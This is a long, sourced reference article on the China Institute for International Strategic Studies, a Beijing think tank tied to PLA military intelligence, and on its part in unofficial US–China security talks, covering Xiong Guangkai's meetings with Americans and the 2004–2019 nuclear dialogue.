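# The China Institute for International Strategic Studies in Unofficial US–China Security Talks

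## What CIISS is and whom it answers to

The China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS, 中国国际战略学会) is a think tank in Beijing that studies world politics and security, advises Chinese officials and hosts foreign scholars, officers and retired officials. It was founded in October 1979. CIISS describes itself as non-governmental, but American specialists say it belongs to the intelligence arm of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. That tie is the main reason Americans want to talk to it.

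For most of CIISS's life, the PLA ran both its operations and its intelligence through the General Staff Department in central Beijing. Michael Pillsbury, an American defence analyst, reported at the end of the 1990s that foreigners could not visit the department. They could visit CIISS, in another part of the city, where "a few retired military attachés and a few civilians" gave outsiders their only view of how the general staff and its intelligence officers judged world affairs. His account appears in *Assessment Institutions*, a survey of Chinese research bodies that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online.

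The intelligence officers mattered because their service, the Second Department of the General Staff, did more than collect information. By one estimate Pillsbury heard, it had as many as 2,000 analysts and other professional staff. According to Pillsbury's interviews, its director apparently also spoke for the PLA in foreign policy discussions below the Politburo. Pillsbury therefore warned against treating the department as a Chinese copy of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which has no such role in policy.

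Americans occasionally meet the PLA through other institutions. After a recent strategic security dialogue in Beijing, an American group from the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR) met representatives of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research academy, which Pillsbury had called the most secretive of the institutes. But the academy is also a research body, and Americans who seek meetings with PLA staff officers mostly meet PLA scholars instead.

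Chinese think tanks differ from American ones in who owns them, according to *China's Research Institutes*, a 2001 paper for the US-China Commission, which advises the US Congress. Ministries, party organs and the PLA own the institutes, fund them and assign them research. In many cases, staff read cables from Chinese embassies, and those who belong to the Communist Party also see secret party papers on foreign affairs. The paper added that the institutes can still innovate within limits. David Shambaugh wrote in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002) that China had no independent think tanks on international relations, although many claimed to be independent. *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024), a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, counted more than 1,900 Chinese think tanks, most of them public organisations inside party and state institutions.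 It described almost a decade of pressure from Xi Jinping's administration to bring their work into line with political agendas.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify meetings of this kind by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. One example is the sixteenth round of the US–China Defense Policy Coordination Talks, held by video on 28 and 29 September 2021. A US deputy assistant secretary of defense and a leader of the PLA's office for foreign military relations co-chaired the talks (Sbragia and Allen 2022, *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy*).

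Track II talks are policy discussions between people who hold no government office or do not speak for their government. On 15 October 2025, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua CISS) held a Track II discussion with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Tsinghua CISS (2025) reports that the scholars discussed trade, India and the groupings of states that China and the United States each favour.

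Track 1.5 lies in between, with serving officials or officers taking part in unofficial talks in a private capacity. CIISS has a long-running programme close to this, though with Japan. Since 2001, it and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a private Japanese body, have hosted exchange visits by serving officers. By April 2018, about 130 Japanese and more than 200 Chinese officers had taken part, despite a suspension of visits in February 2012. The 25 Chinese who travelled that April were of colonel level, and their leader, Major General Ci Guowei, was a deputy director of the PLA's foreign relations office, so "private capacity" describes their role only loosely.

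Shambaugh observed that Chinese think tank staff feed what foreigners tell them into the government's information system, sometimes carry messages that officials cannot send openly, and use Track II to test foreigners' reactions to ideas. The day after giving a talk at a Xinhua news agency research centre in Beijing, Shambaugh visited a different institute, one with military ties, whose staff already had a full typed record of the talk, stamped for careful internal handling. Neither institute was CIISS, but an American visitor to CIISS would be wise to expect similar reporting.

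### Council, chairmen and staff

In *China*, a profile on the website of the Challenges Forum, an international peacekeeping network, CIISS calls itself "a national non-governmental academic organization". Its highest body is a council, which elects the chairman and vice-chairmen who preside over its work. CIISS says it aims to study the international strategic situation and global security, hold exchanges with institutions and public figures at home and abroad, and advise and do research for government departments, the military, and other institutions and enterprises. The PLA is therefore a client by CIISS's own account. The profile also pairs CIISS with the Defence Ministry's peacekeeping office, with which it hosted China's first high-level seminar on peacekeeping in 2004.

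The council has probably not had a free hand in its elections. In the late 1990s the chairman was General Xiong Guangkai, who was also the deputy chief of the general staff responsible for intelligence. The author's note to his *国际关系与国家安全 (English Edition)* lists both as former posts. Xiong was born in Shanghai in 1939 and joined the PLA in 1956, and his meetings with Americans took place in the institute's earlier decades. The next head on record is Chen Guangjun, whom On Think Tanks, a database of research organisations, names as leader for 2021, 2022 and 2023. The database took its details from the institute's website and last updated them in April 2023, so it does not show who runs CIISS in 2026.

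The institute is small by Chinese standards. Pillsbury gave no headcount but described the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a civilian intelligence think tank with about 500 analysts, as much larger. Pillsbury's survey listed sixteen CIISS writers whose work it had cited, including Xiong, Wang Zhenxi and Chen Xiaogong. Wang had been military attaché in Yugoslavia and Romania between 1977 and 1983, then ran the foreign military studies department at the Academy of Military Science. Chen was far from retirement. Peking University's *CHEN Xiaogong* (2025) describes an officer of that name who served as defence attaché in Egypt and the United States and became assistant chief of the general staff in 2007 and deputy commander of the air force in 2009. "Retired attachés" therefore fairly describes the people visitors usually met, but is too narrow for everyone who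 wrote under the institute's name.

Former attachés know foreign capitals well and have practice in talking to foreigners. The Jamestown Foundation's *Modernizing Military Intelligence* noted, however, that the attachés who dominated Chinese military intelligence from 1988 to 2005 lacked operational experience. They would probably have had less to offer an American who wanted to know how PLA commanders planned to fight.

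CIISS also publishes a quarterly, *International Strategic Studies* (*Guoji zhanlüe yanjiu*), in Chinese and English, which Pillsbury thought worth reading because the Second Department had a voice in policy. A ranking at a 2006 forum of Chinese think tanks placed CIISS ninth in the country, according to the US government's Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). The ranking was reportedly based on the number of consultations with the government and reports submitted to it, along with an attempt to assess how influential the advice had been. It therefore reflects how active CIISS was as an adviser more than the quality of its research.

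### The Xiangshan Forum

CIISS's most public activity is co-sponsoring the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference that began in 2006, with the China Association for Military Science, which is subordinate to the Academy of Military Science. The two sponsors share people. A speaker's biography in *Asan Plenum*, from South Korea's Asan Institute think tank, describes a senior colonel at the academy who was both secretary-general of the association's international branch and an adviser at CIISS.

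John Dotson's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2019) describes the forum's ninth meeting, held that October. Chinese media reported more than 1,300 attendees and 76 official delegations. Russia, North Korea, Vietnam, Singapore and other countries sent defence ministers or their deputies. The United States sent Chad Sbragia, then the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, who later co-wrote the study of PLA diplomacy cited above. Sbragia denied that Washington wanted to decouple the two economies and said it would not ask any country to choose sides. A researcher at CICIR praised his remarks as "the rational voice of the U.S. military". China's defence minister, General Wei Fenghe, accused an unnamed country, plainly the United States, of inciting "color revolutions" and toppling lawful governments.

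Dotson regards the forum as part of an effort to build an Asian security order with China at its centre. Whether or not that is right, ministers reading speeches to a large hall in front of the state press will mostly repeat positions that are already public. Foreigners can meet Chinese officers on the sidelines, which may be worth the trip, but they will learn little from the speeches about what the PLA thinks in private. Sponsorship also doesn't show how much of the programme CIISS controls.

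### Military intelligence or the Foreign Ministry?

The one serious disagreement about whom CIISS answers to is between Dotson and Pillsbury. Dotson's article also calls the institute, in parentheses, "a state think tank affiliated with the PRC Foreign Ministry", while Pillsbury had called it subordinate to the Second Department.

The evidence heavily favours Pillsbury over Dotson, who made the contrary claim in a parenthesis and offered no argument for it. Shambaugh, who drew on long personal dealings with the Chinese institutes, also tied CIISS to the Second Department, and left it out of a survey of civilian think tanks because it was "entirely a military organ". A companion article by Bates Gill and James Mulvenon, *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions* (2002), covered the military institutes and described their intelligence, exchange and research work for the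 PLA. Silvia Menegazzi's *Chinese Military Think Tanks* (2015) also listed CIISS among the military bodies. The 2001 commission paper should not count as independent evidence on how these institutes work, since it repeats long passages of Pillsbury's survey almost word for word.

The institute's claim to be non-governmental does not support the view that it answers to the Foreign Ministry, or any other view of whom it answers to. Chinese institutes with intelligence links normally do not disclose their parent body. For example, the Open Source Center found that CICIR's website gave no details of its tie to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and that Chinese media rarely acknowledged the tie.

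The best argument for Dotson's view is that Pillsbury and Shambaugh wrote long before Xi broke up the PLA's old headquarters in January 2016, and CIISS's affiliation could have changed since they wrote. Until the breakup, a single deputy chief of the general staff could oversee both foreign relations and intelligence, the two portfolios that mattered to CIISS. *Article by LTG Qi Jianguo on International Security Affairs* (Bellacqua and Hartnett 2013) translates an essay by one such officer, Lieutenant General Qi Jianguo, who took charge of both in December 2012.

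On 11 January 2016 the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, replaced its four general departments with fifteen smaller organisations. The General Staff Department gave way to a Joint Staff Department, and the Second Department became that department's Intelligence Bureau. The Foreign Affairs Office became the Office for International Military Cooperation and began reporting directly to the commission. A deputy chief of the Joint Staff Department still led talks with foreign militaries. Six years later, however, Sbragia and Allen could not say exactly what part the department played in managing military diplomacy.

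Judging from its history, CIISS presumably followed its parent into the Joint Staff Department, though the reorganisation may have changed its lines of authority in ways outsiders have not seen. The reforms do not seem to have made it a civilian body. In 2018, two years after the reorganisation and a year and a half before Dotson's article, CIISS co-hosted a visit to Japan by a party of PLA colonels under a general from the new cooperation office. Such a programme would be unusual for an institute under the Foreign Ministry.

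The more likely explanation is a mix-up of names. The Foreign Ministry has a think tank called the China Institute of International Studies, or CIIS. Even specialists make mistakes with these names. Menegazzi correctly identified that institute as the ministry's main think tank, but a few lines later gave its initials as "CISS".

### Bodies with similar names

The institute's name appears in English with "of" instead of "for", "Chinese" instead of "China", and in one case "Institution" instead of "Institute". The safest way to identify it is by its Chinese name, 中国国际战略学会. Most of the confusion is with three other organisations.

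| Body | Affiliation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS; FISS in older texts) | Separate foundation set up by PLA officers on leave or retired; strong ties to the Second Department | Pillsbury; Shambaugh |
| China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) | Foreign Ministry | Shambaugh; Menegazzi |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua CISS |

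CFISS is the hardest to distinguish from CIISS, because both had links to the same intelligence department and both employ former attachés. Zhang Tuosheng, who directs the foundation's centre for foreign policy studies, was once deputy defence attaché in London, according to the Asan Institute's *Zhang Tuosheng*. But CFISS has its own staff and has run its own dialogues with Americans, which were separate from CIISS's. Scholars also hold posts at more than one institution, so a participant's name does not show who hosted a meeting. The academic committee of Tsinghua CISS, for example, has included a research fellow from CFISS and a senior adviser from the association that sponsors the Xiangshan Forum with CIISS.

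## 1979 to the early 2000s: American access through Xiong Guangkai and retired attachés

General Xiong Guangkai, who chaired CIISS in the late 1990s and early 2000s, became deputy chief of the general staff for intelligence in January 1996. He apparently held the post until the end of 2005, past the usual retirement age of 65, according to James Mulvenon's article on his departure, *Ding, Dong, The Witch is Dead!* Americans who met him in those years as the head of a small think tank were therefore meeting one of the best-informed officers in China.

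The intelligence post mattered much more than the chairmanship. Peter Mattis (2015) described its holder as the one person in the Chinese government who could draw on every kind of foreign intelligence, because the PLA controlled signals intelligence, imaging satellites and a wide network of human sources. The deputy chief also sat on the Foreign Affairs Leading Small Group, where party leaders discuss foreign policy. Mattis wrote a decade after Xiong left, but his description probably fits Xiong's time too. Mulvenon wrote that Xiong had spent more than ten years shaping Chinese leaders' views on foreign policy, especially on the United States.

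Americans could try to meet Xiong himself, or they could visit CIISS and talk to its retired attachés and civilians. There is some public record of Xiong's meetings but almost none of the visits to CIISS.

### Harvard, Carnegie and the Myers delegation

Xiong spoke at Harvard University in December 1997. That month he also attended the first formal US–China defence consultative talks, a two-day session at the Pentagon with Under Secretary of Defense Walter Slocombe. Pillsbury's *China Debates the Future Security Environment* (2000), which includes his survey of Chinese institutes as an appendix, quotes the Harvard speech at length. Xiong said that there had been 68 local wars or armed conflicts since the start of the 1990s, that seeking world domination would only lead to more war, and that stronger military alliances would not keep the peace. He proposed building global security on the Five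 Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, China's long-standing formula for relations between states.

Xiong gave the Harvard speech as deputy chief of the general staff, so he was speaking for the PLA. Four months later, CIISS printed it on the opening pages of its quarterly. The speech is the only one of his three best-documented American appearances clearly linked to both the PLA and the institute, though CIISS is known only to have published the text.

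The speech also had a Chinese audience. In June 1997 Yang Dazhou, a senior analyst at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had attacked the standard Chinese forecast that the United States was in decline and that five roughly equal powers would replace it. Yang expected the United States to remain a superpower for at least three decades and to keep its alliances with Japan and Germany. He added that China did not qualify as a "pole". General Huang Zhengji, a military intelligence officer, replied in the CIISS quarterly that October. He quoted Yang's article without citing it, called such views ridiculous and insisted that American decline was inevitable.

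Chinese journals almost never carried such open argument. People Pillsbury interviewed in Beijing told him that Xiong's speech was part of the reply, because a senior officer repeating the orthodox view at Harvard sent the reformers an emphatic message. Pillsbury's only evidence was these interviews, and Xiong presumably wanted to persuade Americans as well. But if Pillsbury's sources were right, people at Harvard who did not follow Chinese journals would have missed much of the speech's purpose.

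Xiong's next well-documented appearance was on 10 December 2002, when he met leading American China scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. According to Carnegie's *Sino-U.S. and International Security Issues* (2002), the discussion was closed and off the record, and was part of his visit for a later round of the defence talks. Carnegie published nothing about what he said. A photograph shows him with Michael Swaine, co-director of Carnegie's China programme, and James Steinberg of the Brookings Institution. Carnegie did not mention CIISS, and Xiong was in Washington on official PLA business, so he should count as a PLA representative here.

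Xiong had left the general staff by the third meeting, in June 2006. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, sent ten people to China under General Richard Myers, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The trip probably ran from 17 to 22 June. The council's *General Richard B. Myers, USAF (Ret.) leads AFPC Delegation to China* (2006) dates it to 17–21 June but also mentions six days in China. China Daily's *China 'open' to military exchanges with US* (2006) reported that the group met State Councillor Tang Jiaxuan on Thursday, which was 22 June. Neither account gives the day of the meeting with Xiong.

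The council called Xiong a former intelligence head and did not mention CIISS. He no longer spoke officially for the PLA, and the Americans separately met its serving chief of the general staff, General Liang Guanglie. Mulvenon had reported that Xiong would stay on as head of CIISS, so he may have received them in that role, but neither account confirms this. In China, the delegation discussed the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes, terrorism, Taiwan and military exchanges. The council did not record which of these it discussed with Xiong, or what he said about them.

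The trip was the council's twenty-fourth exchange of this kind in twelve years, so the council had its own access to senior Chinese officials. Xiong's successor, Zhang Qinsheng, who had made his career in training and operations, began receiving foreign military delegations in December 2005. From then on, visitors who met Xiong were no longer meeting the officer in charge of Chinese military intelligence.

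### Visitors to CIISS

CIISS presumably received Americans throughout the period from 1979 to the early 2000s, but there seems to be no published account of a named American delegation. Information is especially scarce for the 1980s. Shambaugh records that in 1980 the civilian intelligence think tank CICIR got permission to meet foreigners so that it could collect intelligence more easily, but there is no comparable account of how CIISS began receiving them.

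The better-documented American delegations went to other institutions. In March 1995 the president of the Academy of Military Science hosted a group from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Over four days its members met more than 50 Chinese strategic experts, including the defence minister, General Chi Haotian. According to Pillsbury's preface to *Chinese Views of Future Warfare* (1997), the visit also gave them the chance to obtain 100 Chinese military books and journals. In October 2001 the chairman and executive director of the US-China Commission visited several civilian institutes. Pillsbury mentioned no visit to CIISS in his paper for the commission that month.

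Some people who wrote for CIISS also spent time in the United States, where Americans could have met them. Chen Xiaogong, the future deputy commander of the air force, had been a visiting fellow at the Atlantic Council. Colonel Chen Feng, who reviewed the events of 1997 for the quarterly, had reportedly worked in the situation room at military intelligence headquarters, and later moved to China's mission to the United Nations in New York.

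Visitors to Beijing could learn things that were not clear from the CIISS quarterly itself. In May 1998, for example, an interviewee told Pillsbury how General Huang's attack on Yang had come to appear there. Huang had submitted it unasked, and the editor had decided that it deserved publication despite its hostile tone and unusual style. Pillsbury does not name the interviewee or say where they met, so the interview may not have taken place at CIISS. Without this account, readers of the journal could easily have assumed that the editor had ordered the attack.

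### Pillsbury's "window"

Pillsbury's survey called CIISS staff the sole "window" on what the general staff thought. His 2001 paper for the US-China Commission dropped "sole" and said only that they "can provide" a window. He did not explain the change, but the later wording is easier to defend, since American scholars also occasionally met Xiong and could read the CIISS quarterly.

Pillsbury argued that the people at CIISS were worth talking to because few foreigners met PLA leaders. That was a good reason to visit, but it does not show that CIISS staff knew what serving intelligence officers were writing, or that they would have told an American if they did. A retired attaché might have known his old service well, but his knowledge could have been years out of date.

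In *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions*, Gill and Mulvenon argued that wider contact with PLA researchers gave foreign scholars an unprecedented chance to test theories and understand the PLA better. It also made their work harder, because they now had to judge the biases and reliability of many new sources. This caution applies especially to CIISS, whose staff had inside knowledge and professional training in dealing with foreigners. Foreign scholars' access to PLA researchers later narrowed under Xi Jinping.

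### Collecting and sending

Shambaugh gives the best description of how Chinese hosts used these meetings, though it is a general account from a survey of civilian institutes. He wrote that staff reported on visitors, carried messages and tested ideas. He added that they also tried to influence foreign governments through foreigners they knew well, which he compared to the old Chinese stratagem of "using barbarians to control barbarians".

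Bonnie Glaser and Phillip Saunders, in *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, likewise found that contact gave Beijing a chance to influence foreign scholars and officials, but also gave Chinese analysts new information and in some cases fundamentally changed how they saw international relations. By 2002 CICIR was receiving foreign delegations every week. Both articles are about civilian institutes, so neither is direct evidence of what CIISS staff did with their visitors. But an institute under military intelligence was probably at least as interested in what Americans told it as civilian institutes were.

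CIISS also had good ways to pass such information to China's top leaders. Menegazzi wrote in 2015 that military think tanks, including CIISS, usually reached them through closed meetings and internal reports. The path was probably shorter while Xiong was chairman, because he dealt directly with the leadership and staff could report to him any American remarks they considered important. For Americans who wanted the PLA to hear a warning or an explanation, this may have been a better reason to visit than anything they hoped to learn.

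Xiong's own work for foreign readers is the clearest example of sending a message. He published his speeches and articles in bilingual Chinese-English books. Li Xiguang (2006) recommended one of them to foreign officials and scholars as first-hand material on Chinese strategy in *The art of security and strategies*, a warm review in the state-run *China Daily*. Li praised Xiong for presenting China as a responsible power and not the "threat" that the Pentagon described. The two editors of the English text had long careers in China's foreign-language media. One had been president of the China International Publishing Group, and the other had run the English department of China Radio International. Foreigners could certainly learn from such a book how the PLA wanted them to see China.

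### Did closeness to intelligence make CIISS informative?

CIISS's tie to military intelligence gave its staff their knowledge, but also a reason to manage what visitors heard. This could mislead visitors, as the dispute over American decline shows. Pillsbury learned that at least a few influential civilian analysts had reportedly written secret studies for China's leaders concluding that the United States might remain a superpower for another 50 years. Nobody would publish that view, because the military and some civilians resisted it. Americans who relied on Xiong's speech and the CIISS quarterly would have wrongly concluded that Chinese experts agreed about American decline.

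According to the same book, no Chinese author in the late 1990s could openly forecast that the United States would grow stronger relative to other major powers. On China's own future as a great power, analysts repeated their leaders' set phrases. In October 1997, for example, Hu Ping, a research fellow at CIISS, published an article titled "Peaceful development is China's long-term strategic orientation". Retired attachés may have spoken more freely over dinner than in print, but that would have been risky because their colleagues were likely to write up the conversation.

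Shambaugh warned against dismissing the think tanks as sources of propaganda or disinformation, since even an official line can be informative. His best example was China's defence white paper of 2000, whose harsh criticism of the United States surprised many foreign analysts. Civilian and military journals had been printing the same criticisms for a year, so a careful reader would have expected them. This is a strong reason to read the journals but a weaker one to travel to Beijing, because anyone with good Chinese and access to a library could have read them at home.

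How much Americans learned from Xiong depends mainly on whether he told Chinese leaders the same things. If he did, listening to him was a good way to learn what military intelligence was advising the leadership, even where his forecasts were wrong. It is plausible that he did, because he had influence over those leaders and because he and Huang, both intelligence officers, took the same line in print. But the internal reports are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the speeches.

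A 1999 case suggests that Americans were better off talking to several institutes. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, the first report to reach China's top leaders apparently came from the Academy of Military Science, which concluded that the attack was deliberate. Analysts there told Glaser and Saunders that their report had shaped the leaders' response because it arrived first. Experts at other institutes admitted privately that a deliberate attack would have made no sense for the United States, but they would not challenge the official conclusion. An American who spoke only to the military researchers would have learned what the leaders had heard, but not that other Chinese experts doubted it.

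## 2004 to 2019: who hosted the talks on nuclear weapons, crises and incidents at sea

Between 2004 and 2019, Americans who wanted to discuss nuclear weapons or military crises with Chinese officers mostly did so through hosts other than CIISS. The best-documented series was the Track 1.5 China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue. Its main Chinese partners were CFISS, the separate foundation with a similar name, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has ties to the Foreign Ministry. A few people from CIISS seem to have attended, but the institute did not run the talks.

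The series grew out of meetings that CFISS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, began in January 2000, according to CSIS's *2008 U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Conference* (2008). The first full conference took place in Beijing in April 2004. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) explains that the US government sponsored unofficial talks because it knew little about the nuclear side of the relationship and officials of the two countries were not discussing it. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction, paid for nearly all of the series. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, was the American organiser for most of the series, working with the Naval Postgraduate School. Rounds usually alternated between Beijing and Hawaii.

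Five Chinese scholars and officers attended the first Hawaii meeting in August 2005 (Twomey, Lavoy and colleagues, *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue*, 2005). Eight came in June 2012, including high-ranking PLA officers, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *7th Annual U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue* (2012) called them the most official delegation yet to attend the Hawaii meetings. Officers from the Second Artillery, the PLA's nuclear missile force (since renamed the Rocket Force), rarely attended the early rounds. Later they sat along the back wall and seldom spoke, and eventually they joined the table and presented papers.

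The Beijing rounds could also lead to meetings with senior commanders. In February 2015 some of the Americans met Vice Admiral Sun Jianguo, a deputy chief of the PLA General Staff, on the sidelines of the dialogue, as others had at the previous round. Xiong Guangkai had held a post of that rank when he chaired CIISS, but by 2015 Americans could meet such officers without going through the institute.

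### The August 2017 round

About 80 experts, officials, officers and observers met in Beijing on 17 and 18 August 2017. Admiral Cecil Haney, a retired head of US Strategic Command, and Major General Qian Lihua, a retired head of the Chinese Defence Ministry's foreign affairs office, opened the meeting. *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2018), the published account, gives the American organisers' view and was not agreed with the Chinese side.

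Much of the discussion was about "strategic stability". Americans mostly used the term narrowly, to mean a balance in which neither side has reason to strike first or race to build more weapons. Chinese participants also used it to describe the whole relationship, including whether the United States was trying to hold China back. By 2017 the Chinese participants had grown comfortable with the term, while Americans were warning that the Trump administration might drop it.

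Missile defence was the hardest subject. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough missiles left to retaliate after an attack. Chinese participants feared that American strikes could destroy most of those missiles and that defences could stop the rest. They worried especially about the Trump administration's plans for layered defences with no stated upper limit. The Americans replied that North Korea's progress made a build-up unavoidable, and asked how much defence would be too much for Beijing. They also said THAAD, the American system deployed in South Korea, did not threaten China's ability to retaliate.

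At the June 2016 round, an American presenter had already explained to the Chinese that THAAD could not intercept China's intercontinental missiles and that its radar would see their launches for only tens of seconds. Beijing had turned down official briefings on the subject. *Reaching an Inflection Point?* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2016) reports that the Chinese had clearly studied the system closely, because they asked specific questions about how quickly the radar could be turned and how many batteries South Korea needed. They left better informed but unconvinced. The exchange was still useful to the Americans, who learned which technical features worried the Chinese.

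In 2017, several Chinese participants proposed a nuclear relationship based on ways to avoid and manage crises, supported by Track 1.5 talks, without a treaty. The Americans also wanted better crisis mechanisms, and both sides thought the existing work between the two militaries was not enough. They disagreed about how likely a crisis was to turn nuclear. Some of the Chinese participants were unconcerned about accidental escalation or about nuclear use by North Korea, Russia or Pakistan.

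The American proposals set out confidence-building measures in stages. First, the United States would explain its coming review of nuclear policy, and China would confirm that it did not want an arsenal as large as the American or Russian one. Next, the two countries would exchange data every year on their programmes and deployments. The United States would reaffirm limits on certain capabilities, and China would limit its multiple-warhead missiles and submarine-launched missiles. Eventually, each would promise not to be the first to attack the other's strategic systems.

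Chinese speakers mainly wanted statements of intent. They asked for a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and for the United States to accept publicly that each country was vulnerable to the other's retaliation. They said the United States should do more because it was the stronger party. The Americans wanted information about Chinese forces, which the Chinese had long been unwilling to give because secrecy helps a small arsenal survive. One Chinese participant in the series compared such requests to a guest asking to see the bedroom and then looking in the closets.

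The 2017 participants planned to review the proposed measures at the next round, but the Beijing rounds due in 2018 and 2019 never took place.

The Americans learned little about the military from the session on the PLA's reorganisation. Chinese speakers said that the reforms would centralise power under the Central Military Commission and leave nuclear policy unchanged. The Americans left with many questions, including who would command the new Rocket Force.

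### Incidents at sea

Incidents at sea came up mainly as one possible cause of a wider crisis. The Chinese at first vetoed escalation and crisis management as agenda topics but later agreed to tabletop exercises. Participants had more freedom in these exercises when the scenario involved fictitious countries, or India and Pakistan. Taiwan remained off limits as a crisis to manage jointly, because Beijing regards it as a domestic matter.

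The fullest discussion was in February 2015. The listed presenters were Zhang Tuosheng of CFISS and Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment. Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2015), in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*, report that the Chinese speaker named five likely kinds of crisis: over Taiwan, over Korea, in the East China Sea, between military forces at sea, and in space or cyberspace. The speaker thought disputes involving a third country were the most dangerous, and said hotlines were of little use unless they reached people with authority to decide.

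The American speaker listed possible triggers for a crisis, including a collision or similar incident at sea, American exercises near China's coast, and a Chinese attempt to seize islands held by a US ally. The speaker said that both countries had tended to show resolve early in a crisis and that each could mistake the other's restraint for escalation. The proposed remedies were joint investigations of maritime incidents, direct links between the two navies and between US Pacific Command and the PLA's operations department, and an agreed glossary of crisis terms.

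By the 2016 round, the two governments had signed memoranda on encounters at sea and in the air and on giving notice of major military activities. One speaker credited these with improving each side's understanding of the other's intentions. One of the more surprising Chinese suggestions that year was that the US Navy should carry out its freedom of navigation operations in the South China Sea without announcing them, because publicity forced China to protest. If this reflected official thinking, it suggests that Beijing objected partly to the publicity. The Americans asked China to stop large-scale land reclamation and further militarisation in the South China Sea.

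Several more American organisations worked with Chinese partners other than CIISS. The National Committee on US–China Relations held a security dialogue with CFISS, and the US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, ran a project on crises with CICIR, the civilian intelligence think tank. CICIR had held annual talks on cyber-security with CSIS since 2009. The arms control association co-hosted a separate Track 1.5 series with a research centre in Monterey, California. The series' April 2016 meeting covered nuclear security, disarmament and strategic stability, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Eighth US-China Conference on Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation* (2016).

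### What the Americans learned and why the series ended

Santoro and Gromoll judged that the nuclear dialogue's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Both were long-time participants and Santoro helped organise it, so they had reasons to think well of it, but they also describe its failures at length. They concede that the Americans gave away more information than they received. Most of what the Americans shared was already public, however, while the Chinese provided information that was hard to find elsewhere.

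The Chinese participants took three to five years to move past prepared talking points. In the late 2000s they began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. They disclosed that experts in Beijing had debated whether China could keep its no-first-use policy if conventional strikes were destroying its nuclear forces, and that the policy had remained in place. In 2016 they reported that the PLA had orders to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join arms control talks. The Americans could hardly have learned either fact from published Chinese sources.

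The most important discovery may have been a disagreement about attacks on satellites. Some Chinese participants argued that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because US forces depend on them and would have to back down. The Americans answered that such an attack could even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed not to believe them at first, but both sides then began to take the subject more seriously. Such a misunderstanding could start a war, so finding it was a strong argument for holding the talks.

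A summary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) warned that the terms Chinese participants used in unofficial talks did not always match those in Chinese military texts, because the defence industry and the Second Artillery had not worked together on nuclear terminology. The Chinese experts also had limited influence on their government. By the mid-2010s several of them favoured official nuclear talks, but one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us".

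The main American goal was official talks, which the dialogue never produced. For years the Chinese said that conditions were not ripe, and later that the unofficial talks made official ones unnecessary. In late summer 2018 they said they were not ready to host that autumn's Beijing round. In May 2019 no Rocket Force officers came to Hawaii, and the Chinese delegation was noticeably less senior. When the Chinese did not commit to a Beijing round that autumn either, the American side suspended the series. It gave the Chinese until March 2020 to set a new date, but they did not set one.

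### Xi's controls on think tanks

In April 2015, two months after the round that covered incidents at sea, the Jamestown Foundation published Menegazzi's argument that meetings with PLA scholars were about to become less useful. Xi had called for think tanks with "Chinese characteristics", and government plans required them to combine an international reputation with strict political loyalty by 2020. Menegazzi expected more exchanges with foreigners but less independent thinking in them. She added that most PLA "officers" at international conferences were academics whose rank did not mean they had served on active duty. Two of her examples, Zhu Chenghu and Xu Weidi of the PLA's National Defense University, had attended the nuclear dialogue.

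The best evidence against her prediction is the June 2016 meeting, held fourteen months later, which Cossa and colleagues found more positive than they had expected. Most of the Chinese participants avoided the usual talking points, hardly mentioned Xi's pronouncements, and offered concrete ideas, although mostly about how the United States could reassure China. Santoro and Gromoll also thought some Chinese papers from the later years were the best of the series, and a few were ground-breaking.

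The decline in 2018 and 2019 fits Menegazzi's argument better, but it has other possible causes. Santoro and Gromoll suggested that the missile officers might have stayed away because of immigration problems or in protest at American sanctions. Relations between the two countries were also getting worse. In this dialogue, at least, the Chinese who came still talked fairly openly after Xi's changes began, and the bigger problem for the Americans was that senior people stopped coming.

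### CIISS staff on the participant lists

Three people on the published lists appear to have come from CIISS. The participant list for the June 2006 round in Beijing describes two of them, Hu Yumin and Jiang Zhenxi, as research fellows at the "China Institute for International and Strategic Studies". The extra "and" makes the name resemble that of CFISS, but the list gives CFISS's staff separately, so the two were probably from CIISS. The list does not link either to a particular topic.

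Hu had a larger role in January 2013. The agenda from Pacific Forum (2013) lists him as the Chinese presenter in the opening session, on nuclear policy and the spread of nuclear weapons, including what might follow if Iran came close to having one. On 30 January the organisers held a separate meeting on space security. Its participants included Hu and Gong Xianfu, a retired major general and vice-chairman of CIISS. Gong's entry in the participant list gives the institute's name correctly, but he was not listed as a presenter. The same list also places Teng Jianqun at CIISS, probably by mistake, since the list for that week's nuclear meeting places Teng at the Foreign Ministry's institute.

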